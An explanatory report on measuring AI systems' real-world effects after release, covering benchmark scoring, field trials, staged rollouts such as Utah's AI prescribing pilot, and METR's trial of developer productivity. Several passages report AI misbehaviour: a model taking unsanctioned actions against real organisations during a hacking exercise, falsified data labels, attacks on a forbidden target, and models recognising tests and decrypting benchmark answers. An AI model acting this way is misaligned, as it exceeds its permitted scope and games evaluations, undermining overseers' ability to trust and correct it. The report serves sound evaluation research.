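# Measuring the real-world impact of AI after release

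## What tests before release measure and what they miss

Measuring the real-world impact of AI means finding out what changes when people and organisations use an AI system, such as whether work goes faster or someone comes to harm. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to write prose and computer code and, increasingly, to take actions such as sending an email. Researchers study these effects through experiments on real work, records of use, accident reports and long-run studies of people and economies. This evidence is scarcer than the results of pre-release tests, which evaluate a model or system in controlled conditions before its developer makes it available. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that such tests are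 now common and valuable. However, the controlled settings leave out much of what happens in real use.

Many pre-release tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers use them to compare models. In other tests, experts probe a model for weaknesses. Developers publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model.

### What a score means

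OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple test in which the model is given a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem. Suppose the task is to find a museum's opening hours for this Sunday. The model passes if it says that search is not working, gives the usual hours and warns the user to check them. It fails if it confidently answers "10 to 5", even if those hours are correct, because the test measures whether the model discloses the missing tool, not whether its answer is accurate.

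The score is the share of runs that fail. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is useful for comparing the two models, but it does not measure how often chatbot answers mislead people. Estimating that would require knowing how often search breaks in ordinary use, how often people ask for something that depends on it, and whether they notice. OpenAI also ran the test without the standing instructions its products give the model to prevent this sort of deception, so the failure rate in those products may well be lower.

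Scoring rules can matter as much as the tasks. HealthBench, a public benchmark of answers to health questions, awards points for meeting criteria on a list, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 out of 100 to 64.7. On the general version, the adjustment reverses a ranking based on the same answers. The older GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trails by 56.5 to 58.3 after it.

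### What pre-release tests do well

Pre-release tests are quick and can catch a fault while there is still time to fix it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. SecureBio, which assesses whether models could assist biological misuse, received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, with the outer layer of biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them, and released the model on November 17. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered the weakness, but a few days of testing had shown that a second line of defence was missing.

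Tests before release are also repeatable. After OpenAI found that it had misconfigured its HealthBench evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, it published corrected values within three weeks of the original card. Nobody can rerun a month of work in a real office that way. Testers can also hold everything fixed except the model, which is why benchmarks have been so useful for comparing systems and, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) acknowledges, for speeding up technical progress.

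Perhaps most important, these tests take place before the public is exposed to the system, though how much they protect people depends on how well the tester seals off the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In some runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

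### From a score to an effect

Several steps separate a benchmark score from a change in the world. For example, a town council might be thinking of buying an AI assistant to draft its clerks' replies to residents' letters.

The council buys a product, which combines a model with instructions, tools, filters and a screen to work in. Any of these can change the result. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with stronger safeguards on Fable (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the blogger paddo, points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for the previous version, Fable 5.1. According to the footnote, the cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. The affected tasks, by paddo's account, had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

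Added instructions can have a larger effect. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with many ambiguous requests and counted unintended outcomes, such as purchases nobody had authorised. It then repeated the test with a policy on when the model should stop and ask the user. The rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Testing the models without the policy would therefore overstate the difference between them as users receive them, because the policy reduces the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's from more than five to less than three.

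The outcome also depends on the clerk, who may trust a wrong draft, rewrite a good one, or not use the assistant at all. A benchmark of draft letters doesn't measure these choices, which vary with the clerk's skill and habits and with the time of day.

The organisation can then reduce or increase a gain. If a supervisor must sign every letter and can sign only so many a day, faster drafting means more letters wait for a signature, but no more replies go out. The council might stop requiring the signature, and get more from the assistant than any test of drafting would suggest. It might also cut posts, which would save money but leave residents waiting as long as before.

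A system's effect also depends on how society responds to it. Residents have AI too, and if it makes complaining easier, the council may receive more letters than before. Vadlamani and colleagues list related problems: users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and new uses appear after release that nobody tested. So a ten-point rise in a benchmark score doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in letters answered, and some trials have contradicted what benchmark scores led people to expect.

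### The vocabulary of field measurement

The council could measure the assistant's effect by running a randomized controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people or tasks by chance to AI or to a comparison condition. Suppose it employs 200 clerks (the figures here are invented). A computer randomly picks 100 to work with the assistant for a month, while the other 100 work without it. Because the groups are formed by chance, quick or enthusiastic clerks are about equally likely to be in either. If clerks could choose, the enthusiasts would mostly choose the AI, and the council could not separate the assistant's effect from that of enthusiasm.

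At the end of the month, clerks with the assistant have closed an average of 22 letters a day and the others 20. The council wants to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI. Here, that is how many letters the first hundred clerks would have closed that month without the assistant. Nobody can observe this, so the council uses the comparison group to estimate it. The difference of two letters a day, or 10%, is an estimate of uplift, the change in what people achieve because they have access to AI. Uplift can be zero or negative.

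Asking users how they would have done without the model is a common method, but a much weaker one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card on an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one biology scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but testing that belief would require a comparison group working without the model.

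Chance in how clerks were assigned to the two groups might also explain part of the council's two extra letters a day. A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. Suppose each group has 100 clerks, and the daily average varies from clerk to clerk with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 6 letters. The standard error of the difference is then √(6²/100 + 6²/100), or about 0.85, and the 95% confidence interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 0.85, or roughly 0.3 to 3.7 letters. If the council repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true uplift. With only 25 clerks in each group, the same averages would give an interval from −1.3 to 5.3, and the council could not rule out that the assistant slows its clerks down.

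Studying more clerks would narrow the interval, but it would not make "letters closed" the right thing to count. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. If a clerk closes a letter with a fluent but mistaken reply, the resident may write again the following week, and the count then includes two closed letters for one problem. HealthBench has the same problem in a laboratory setting, because it tends to give longer answers higher scores. External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and model versions. The council's 10% might not hold in a neighbouring town with more experienced clerks, in the month when tax bills go out, or after the supplier replaces the model.

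### Why a well-made test can still mislead

Even a carefully built test, with a sensible scoring rule, can give the wrong impression of how a system will behave after release.

Tests can miss behaviour partly because outputs vary from run to run. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and in a long task a small early difference can lead to a very different result. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of the AISI exercise. If runs are independent and that is the true rate, a tester would have a 79% chance of missing the behaviour in one run and about a 50% chance of missing it in three. Even with 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 11% to 35%. Rarer behaviour takes far more runs to detect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task conducted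 by the evaluator Apollo Research. At that rate, a tester would need around 1,760 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

Real users also ask for different things than testers do. Suppose the council's assistant drafts a usable reply to 95% of routine letters and 60% of disputes. It would score 77.5% on a test set in which half the letters are disputes. In an office where one letter in ten is a dispute, the same assistant would draft usable replies to 91.5% of letters. Testers often have good reason to include many hard cases, since easy ones no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI builds several of its safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

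The rate of misbehaviour found in a test can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI planted a second, forbidden target in some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use and had Sol redo the final step in simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of those tasks. The two tests count different kinds of behaviour, so the choice of tasks does not explain the whole gap, but either rate alone would mislead a reader. The simulated tasks are closer to real work, though OpenAI cautions that its employees use the model differently from the public.

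The most awkward problem is that some models show signs of recognising a test, which developers call evaluation awareness. Developers look for it in the reasoning a model writes out before answering or in its internal workings. It has become more common in the newest models. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, showed it in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Capability tests are vulnerable too. Benchmark answers leak onto the public web, and *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which a model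 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes how a model behaves, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Cheema criticises Anthropic's card for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. One outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57% and 53%). The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

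When OpenAI excluded every simulated coding task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, GPT-6 Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, which offers some reassurance. However, this check misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research saw frequent signs that Astra recognised its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

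Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it would in real use, because it may act carelessly if it believes its environment is simulated. That belief may also be wrong. AISI notes that in earlier incidents models described parts of a real environment as simulated and then took actions outside their assigned scope.

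## Choosing the question and the method

People can mean different things when they ask whether an AI system works after release. A hospital manager may want to know whether an assistant saves doctors time, while a regulator wants to know whether it has hurt anyone, and evidence that answers one question can be nearly useless for the other. Researchers and officials have published several agendas for this kind of measurement since 2024. They agree that tests before release are not enough, but they differ on whether to observe a single system, the people using it, or the whole chain from model to social effect.

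### What the main agendas propose

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) take the widest view in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They want governments to link information on how companies build AI models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow.

Different organisations usually hold each kind of information. Stein and colleagues give the example of software that screens job applications. The company that hosts the underlying model can see how much of its traffic comes from recruitment, while the firm that sells the screening product knows how employers use it. Complaints of discrimination go to a regulator or a court, which may not know that a dozen employers' products run on the same model. Joining these records could reveal that a dozen seemingly unrelated complaints have one source. Stein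 and colleagues also want governments to tie what they learn to specific remedies, because incident reporting in healthcare works best alongside standard corrective actions.

They think governments are best placed to lead, and suggest starting with incident reports and a short list of data requests to companies, such as usage by industry and region. One suggested use of linked records is to compare economic outcomes with regional AI use. But regions that adopt AI early may also be richer or have different industries, so the comparison alone can't show that AI caused the difference in outcomes.

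Rao and colleagues look at the individual deployed system. Their NIST report, known as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** do people understand the system and get good output from it?
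- **Security:** is it open to attack or misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it have properties with wide effects downstream, and do they help people flourish?

Much of the report explains why this is difficult. Five groups of challenges apply to all six categories: a shortage of trusted methods and tools, poor visibility into systems, the pace of change, organisational incentives and culture, and the resources required. One mundane example is that employees may use AI at work through personal accounts, which leaves their employer's logs incomplete. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material in the papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

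The report deliberately leaves out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. Even its "large-scale impacts" category covers the properties of a system. An employer could do all six kinds of monitoring well and still not know whether AI was changing employment in its town.

Records and logs also show little about what people do with an AI system's answers. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose collecting that evidence through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Standing panels of users would work remotely through shared scenarios with commercial AI systems, then report whether they used the output, worked around it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios without people. If the scripted sessions solved a freight-routing problem nearly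 every time but half the panel abandoned the tool midway, a transport company would want to know about the dropouts, which a benchmark would not measure, before buying.

Shared scenarios make results comparable across organisations, and nobody has to expose their own data. However, panellists who are only pretending to do a job, such as dispatching lorries, face no real consequences for mistakes. FRAME would produce something between a pre-release test and a study of real work. It was still building its infrastructure when the paper appeared.

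The fourth agenda, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about technical safety research. It followed a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its research priorities include field tests, which it suggests may begin with limited, controlled trials and gradually expand into real-world settings, as drug trials do. The comparison leaves open how large each stage should be and which results should permit the next one.

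### Which method answers which question

Six methods cover most of the questions in these agendas. The times in the table are rough estimates for researchers who already have permission to use the data.

| Method | Question it answers | Time and data | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial | Does access to this AI change how much people get done, or how well? | Weeks to months; random assignment and the same outcome measures for both groups | Rare harms, effects that appear after the trial, or results for very different workplaces |
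| Misuse uplift study | Does access make people more able to carry out a harmful task? | Days to months; volunteers with and without AI, a safe stand-in task and expert graders | How many people would attempt the real act, or whether success on the stand-in would carry over |
| Usage monitoring | What do people use the system for, and how is that changing? | Continuous once running; logs from the companies that host the model or sell the product | What users did afterwards, or what they would have done without AI |
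| Incident reporting | In what ways does the system cause harm? | Months to years; reports detailed enough to trace a cause | How common the harm is, unless someone also knows the amount of use |
| Long-run study | How do people's skills, health or habits change as they keep using AI? | A year or more; repeated measurements of the same people | Quick answers, or the effects of a model that came out last month |
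| Society-wide analysis | Has AI changed employment, inequality or other conditions across a population? | Usually years; official statistics plus data on who adopted AI and when | Which product was responsible, or what happened to a particular person |

Field trials and misuse uplift studies compare people who have the AI with people who don't, while usage logs and incident reports record only what happened. A log can show that most nurses on a ward open an assistant every day, but not whether their patients are better off. In long-run and society-wide studies, researchers can rarely assign AI at random for years or to a whole region, so they must find a comparison some other way.

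### One decision, worked through

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy an AI assistant that drafts discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The hospital sends 2,000 letters a month (all figures in this example are invented).

A hospital considering an AI assistant that drafts doctors' letters should begin by writing down which findings would change its decision. For example, it might decide to buy the assistant if doctors save at least five minutes a letter and the letters contain no more medication errors than before. It can test both conditions in a field trial by randomly assigning half its doctors to use the assistant for two months. Pharmacists then check a sample of letters without knowing which ones the AI drafted.

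The hospital might answer both questions with the trial and still miss the failure that matters most. Suppose the assistant drops a vital blood thinner from one letter in 5,000. Doctors using the assistant write about 2,000 of the letters in the trial, so the chance that none of those letters contains this mistake is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or about 67%. If the hospital then uses the assistant for all 24,000 letters it writes a year, it should expect about five such mistakes annually. It therefore also needs an incident reporting channel that is open to family doctors and pharmacists outside the hospital, since they are most likely to notice the mistakes.

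Usage monitoring can help a hospital decide what to investigate. If the share of AI drafts that doctors send without editing rises from 30% to 80% in six months, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The hospital can't tell which from the usage log alone, but it can have pharmacists check a random sample of the unedited letters.

Other methods are less useful for this purchase. Junior doctors might lose the ability to summarise a case, which is a serious concern, but finding out would take years. The hospital would do better to join a study across many hospitals than to delay its decision. A misuse uplift study would not help, because writing discharge letters is not a dangerous skill.

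A regulator looking at the same assistant would have less reason to care about the five minutes, and could use staff reports to study the blood-thinner mistake. If 200 hospitals of this size use the assistant, the mistake occurs about 18 times a week. Even if staff report only one case in ten, the regulator would receive nearly two reports a week and could spot a pattern that no single hospital would see.

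### When evidence comes too late

The most serious objection to relying on evidence gathered after release is that some harms can't be corrected once they appear. The hospital can correct its mistakes by cancelling the contract. But if an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, the first incident report would arrive after the epidemic had begun, and a careful estimate of the system's effect would be of little use.

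Song and colleagues discuss what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Early precautions against an emerging risk can turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm.

Researchers can gather some of this evidence before release. For example, they can run a misuse uplift study with a few dozen volunteers and a harmless stand-in task. Song and colleagues also recommend methods from fields such as nuclear safety and aerospace, where engineers estimate the probability of accidents that have not yet happened.

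The other part is to release the system in stages. A developer gives it to a small group, measures outcomes chosen in advance, and expands access only if the results meet a set standard. An early failure could then affect a hundred people instead of a hundred million.

A small release stage can easily miss a rare harm, just as a few test runs can miss rare behaviour. If none of n users is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100 users, that limit is about 3%. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users with no serious harm.

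Staging works for harms that grow with the number of users and appear soon enough for the developer to stop the next expansion. It protects much less against misuse, because one capable and malicious person in an early group might be enough to cause the harm. Staging also fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. Stein and colleagues point out that people could run such models on their own hardware, where collecting data at scale would be difficult, and the developer can't recall the copies. So for the most severe misuse, the decision to release has to rest mainly on evidence from before release.

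### Utah's staged pilot of AI prescribing

Utah is trying staged release in medicine. On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The pilot accepts adults with mild to moderate acne. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. Patients answer questions and scan their face with a phone. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin.

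ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

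One strength of the design is that Nolla can't decide on its own that the pilot is going well. It must also send the state monthly reports on patients and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla's agreement with the state (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars it from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs and allows it to share records with state-vetted auditors.

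Whether a system meets a threshold such as 95% agreement depends on what counts as agreement. In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the figure to 97%. Nolla's target falls between the two figures, so the same results could pass or fail. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review.

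Even with an agreed way of counting, the stages will miss some harms, most obviously rare ones. If none of 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. If the true rate were one in 5,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no cases in the first 500 patients. The stages can also miss harms that develop slowly, because the first two can take as little as 12 weeks in total.

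Physicians may also miss the same things the AI misses. The 97% figure for Doctronic refers to whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had collected. If an app never asks about a relevant allergy, the AI and the doctor reviewing its work could both approve the same wrong cream. Measuring how often they agree would not reveal the mistake, though Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients might.

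The results may not hold for other patients or drugs either. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, whom the current pilot excludes. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes concerns about the renewal pilot, including the risks when a medicine needs frequent dose adjustments or a patient's condition can change rapidly. Success with mild acne would be weak evidence about those cases. A pilot with 500 patients also can't show how dermatologists' waiting lists or the total number of prescriptions would change if most people in the state used the app.

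Finally, the stages as Nolla describes them include no comparison group. The company presents the pilot as a way to reach people who would otherwise wait or go without care, but its patients might have seen a dermatologist anyway or recovered with an over-the-counter treatment. Utah could measure the effect of access to the app by accepting 1,000 applicants, randomly choosing 500 to start immediately, asking the others to wait three months, and then comparing the two groups' skin.

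## Designing a randomized trial of AI on real work

A computer can randomly assign people or tasks in seconds, but it is harder to decide what counts as using AI, what to measure, and what to do when someone in the comparison group uses a chatbot anyway.

A trial that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 is a useful example because METR published so much detail about it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This result applies only to those 16 people and to the tools of February to June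 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

Two later works cover such trials more generally. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines, drawn mostly from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems they had met when running uplift studies.

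### Define the treatment

The treatment is whatever the AI group gets and the comparison group doesn't. Researchers can fix one model and one tool, which ties the result to a known product. They can also let people use whatever they like, which is closer to real work but gives an average across different models and tools. METR took the second approach. It gave developers Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, which they mostly used with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but they could use any other AI tool or none. METR therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, the blogger Sean Goedecke praises the study for using up-to-date tools, since many studies of the time relied on older models.

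The comparison condition needs the same care, because any measured gain is relative to what people would otherwise use. One practitioner pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that programmers had simpler autocomplete tools before they had AI coding assistants. METR banned generative AI on the comparison tasks but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change during a trial without the supplier telling anyone. A practitioner who had worked on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had started refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, though it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants get the update earlier than others, the AI group is no longer receiving one treatment. This problem may show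 up as a sudden change in the measured effect on a particular date. Researchers can ask the supplier to keep the model fixed for the length of the study and can log the version used in each session. If that isn't possible, they can run the same few prompts every week and look for changes.

The amount of training participants receive is also part of the treatment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives the example that participants may not realise they can upload a photo of a failed laboratory experiment and ask for help. Training makes sense in a study that measures the most people could do with a model. An employer that wants to know what will happen in an ordinary office should give only the training it would give its staff. METR gave each developer a 30-minute call, which included practice with Cursor, and sent occasional tips.

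### Choose whether to randomize tasks, people or teams

When a trial randomizes tasks, each person works both with and without AI, so differences between fast and slow workers largely cancel out. This is how METR could learn something from only 16 developers. They listed their tasks before the tasks were randomly assigned, so nobody could split one job into three easy ones after learning that AI was available. The design's weakness is that one task can affect the next. A developer might learn something from the AI and use it later on a task without AI, or start that task tired. The design also can't show how working with AI every day for a year affects someone.

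Randomizing people lets a trial measure longer-term effects but takes more participants, because some of the difference between groups comes from who happened to be in them. The estimate will also be wrong if colleagues in different groups help each other. Suppose the assistant at the town council with 200 clerks, described earlier, really adds two letters a day per clerk. If clerks with the assistant pass AI-drafted templates to colleagues without it, and those colleagues each close half a letter more a day, the council will measure a gain of only 1.5 letters. One sign of this spillover is that clerks without the assistant speed up after the trial starts, but only if they sit near someone who has it.

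Randomizing whole teams prevents most spillover but makes the estimate less precise. Clerks in the same team tend to have similar results because they share a manager and handle the same kind of letters, so ten clerks from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' results, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The council's interval of 0.3 to 3.7 extra letters would become −0.3 to 4.3. If the council randomizes teams but analyses the data as if it had randomized individuals, it will report the narrower interval and overstate the precision of its estimate.

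### Choose outcomes that AI can't inflate

Earlier trials of AI coding tools often counted lines of code or the changes that programmers submitted. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because its code can be wordier and programmers can split one change into several. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more code with AI, after adjusting for how long the tasks were expected to take. The difference could easily be due to chance, but counting lines would have suggested a productivity gain even though the tasks took longer with AI.

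METR measured the time developers took to finish a task, including any corrections after another developer had reviewed the work. Developers could save time by working carelessly, but reviewers on these projects normally reject code that falls short of their strict standards. Corrections after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that chance could explain. METR paid developers $150 an hour. A fee per task might have encouraged them to rush. The developers reported their own times, so METR checked them against screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the reported times showed a 24% slowdown with AI, and the recordings showed 25%.

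Few workplaces have reviewers this strict, and in many trials someone has to grade written work. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a grader who rewards polish will overestimate the benefit. The error shows when grades rise but later results, such as the number of repeat letters, don't improve. Under the 33 guidelines, graders should not know which work involved AI, and researchers should check that different graders give similar scores. A grader may still recognise the AI's style, so it helps to score factual accuracy separately.

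### Register the analysis in advance

Before collecting data, researchers can post a dated public plan that states the main outcome, the rules for excluding data and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Some of the most interesting patterns appear only in the data, and researchers can still report them as long as they label them exploratory.

The size of the slowdown METR measured depends on the method of analysis. METR's main method gives 19%, while a simple comparison of average times gives 34%. Including only developers who finished all their tasks without AI gives 42%. Making extreme assumptions about missing review times gives 14% or 23%. All of these are slowdowns, which gives some confidence in the direction of the effect. But a researcher who chose the method after seeing the results could have reported anything from 14% to 42% and given a reason for the choice.

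Testing more outcomes and subgroups raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose researchers test 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups, and AI has no effect on any of them. If the 48 tests are independent and use the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^48, or about 91%. A result is suspect when the headline outcome isn't the one in the registered plan, or when the effect appears in a single subgroup that nobody had mentioned beforehand.

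### Monitor who actually uses AI

Office workers in the control group of an AI trial can often open a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating for this reason. METR labelled 54 usable recordings of tasks where AI wasn't allowed and found three in which the developer had used it, at least once apparently by accident. People who are allowed to use AI also don't always use it. In about 16% of the 44 recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model.

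The guidelines recommend comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of who used the AI, and estimating the effect of actual use separately. Suppose 80% of the council's clerks who are given the assistant use it, and 20% of the other clerks use an equally good chatbot of their own. The measured difference of two letters a day then reflects a gap of only 60 percentage points in AI use. Among clerks whose use of AI depended on the assignment, the effect is about 2 ÷ 0.6, or 3.3 letters a day. The council should use the two-letter figure to decide whether to buy the assistant, since some clerks will ignore it after the purchase too.

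Removing control participants who break the rules, as some practitioners suggest, can bias the results. The clerks who secretly use AI may be those with the hardest letters, and without them the control group looks faster than it should. It is better to prevent rule-breaking by lending participants laptops that block AI sites or scheduling the groups at different times. Researchers can also offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Paying for good performance makes participants' effort more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

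Participants always know whether they have AI, and this alone can change their behaviour. People without it may work harder to prove a point or lose interest, and people with it may use it more than they normally would. Several developers in METR's trial said the experiment had led them to overuse AI. When Becker and colleagues compared them with developers who reported normal use, they found no clear difference in the slowdown.

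### Analyse the ratio of times

METR calculated the effect by dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it, then subtracting one. A result of 0.19 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The times ranged from minutes to many hours, and a few long tasks can dominate an average. METR therefore worked with logarithms, which turn proportional changes into differences. In an invented example, a developer without AI takes 30 minutes on a short task and 200 on a long one. With AI, equally hard tasks take 45 and 192 minutes. Total time rises by 3%, from 230 to 237 minutes. On the log scale, the changes are ln(45/30) = 0.405 and ln(192/200) = −0.041. Their average is 0.182, which converts back to e^0.182 = 1.20, a slowdown of 20%. An employer could use the 3% to work out how many hours it would lose, while the 20% is the typical proportional change in a task.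 The two figures agree if AI changes short and long tasks by the same proportion, as METR's model assumes.

METR's full model was a regression, which estimates the effect of AI while adjusting for how hard each task looked:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The forecast is how long the developer expected the task to take without AI, written down before the coin flip. METR's 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174, because e^0.174 is 1.19. By chance, the tasks with AI had slightly longer forecasts, averaging 116 minutes against 106. Dividing the simple ratio of 1.34 by 116/106 lowers the estimated slowdown from 34% to about 22%, and the regression lowers it to 19%.

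Almost everyone had expected the opposite result:

| Estimate | Effect of AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The developers' estimates after the trial are the most important of these for anyone planning a study. After weeks of doing tasks with and without AI, the developers still believed it had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a survey in place of the trial would have wrongly shown a substantial gain. However, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

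### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten.

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so a slowdown doesn't explain why they kept using it. Overoptimism is one explanation, because people who believe a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop. The other four factors concern the work itself. The developers knew their projects very well, having worked on them for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and depended on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd line had to stay. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output.

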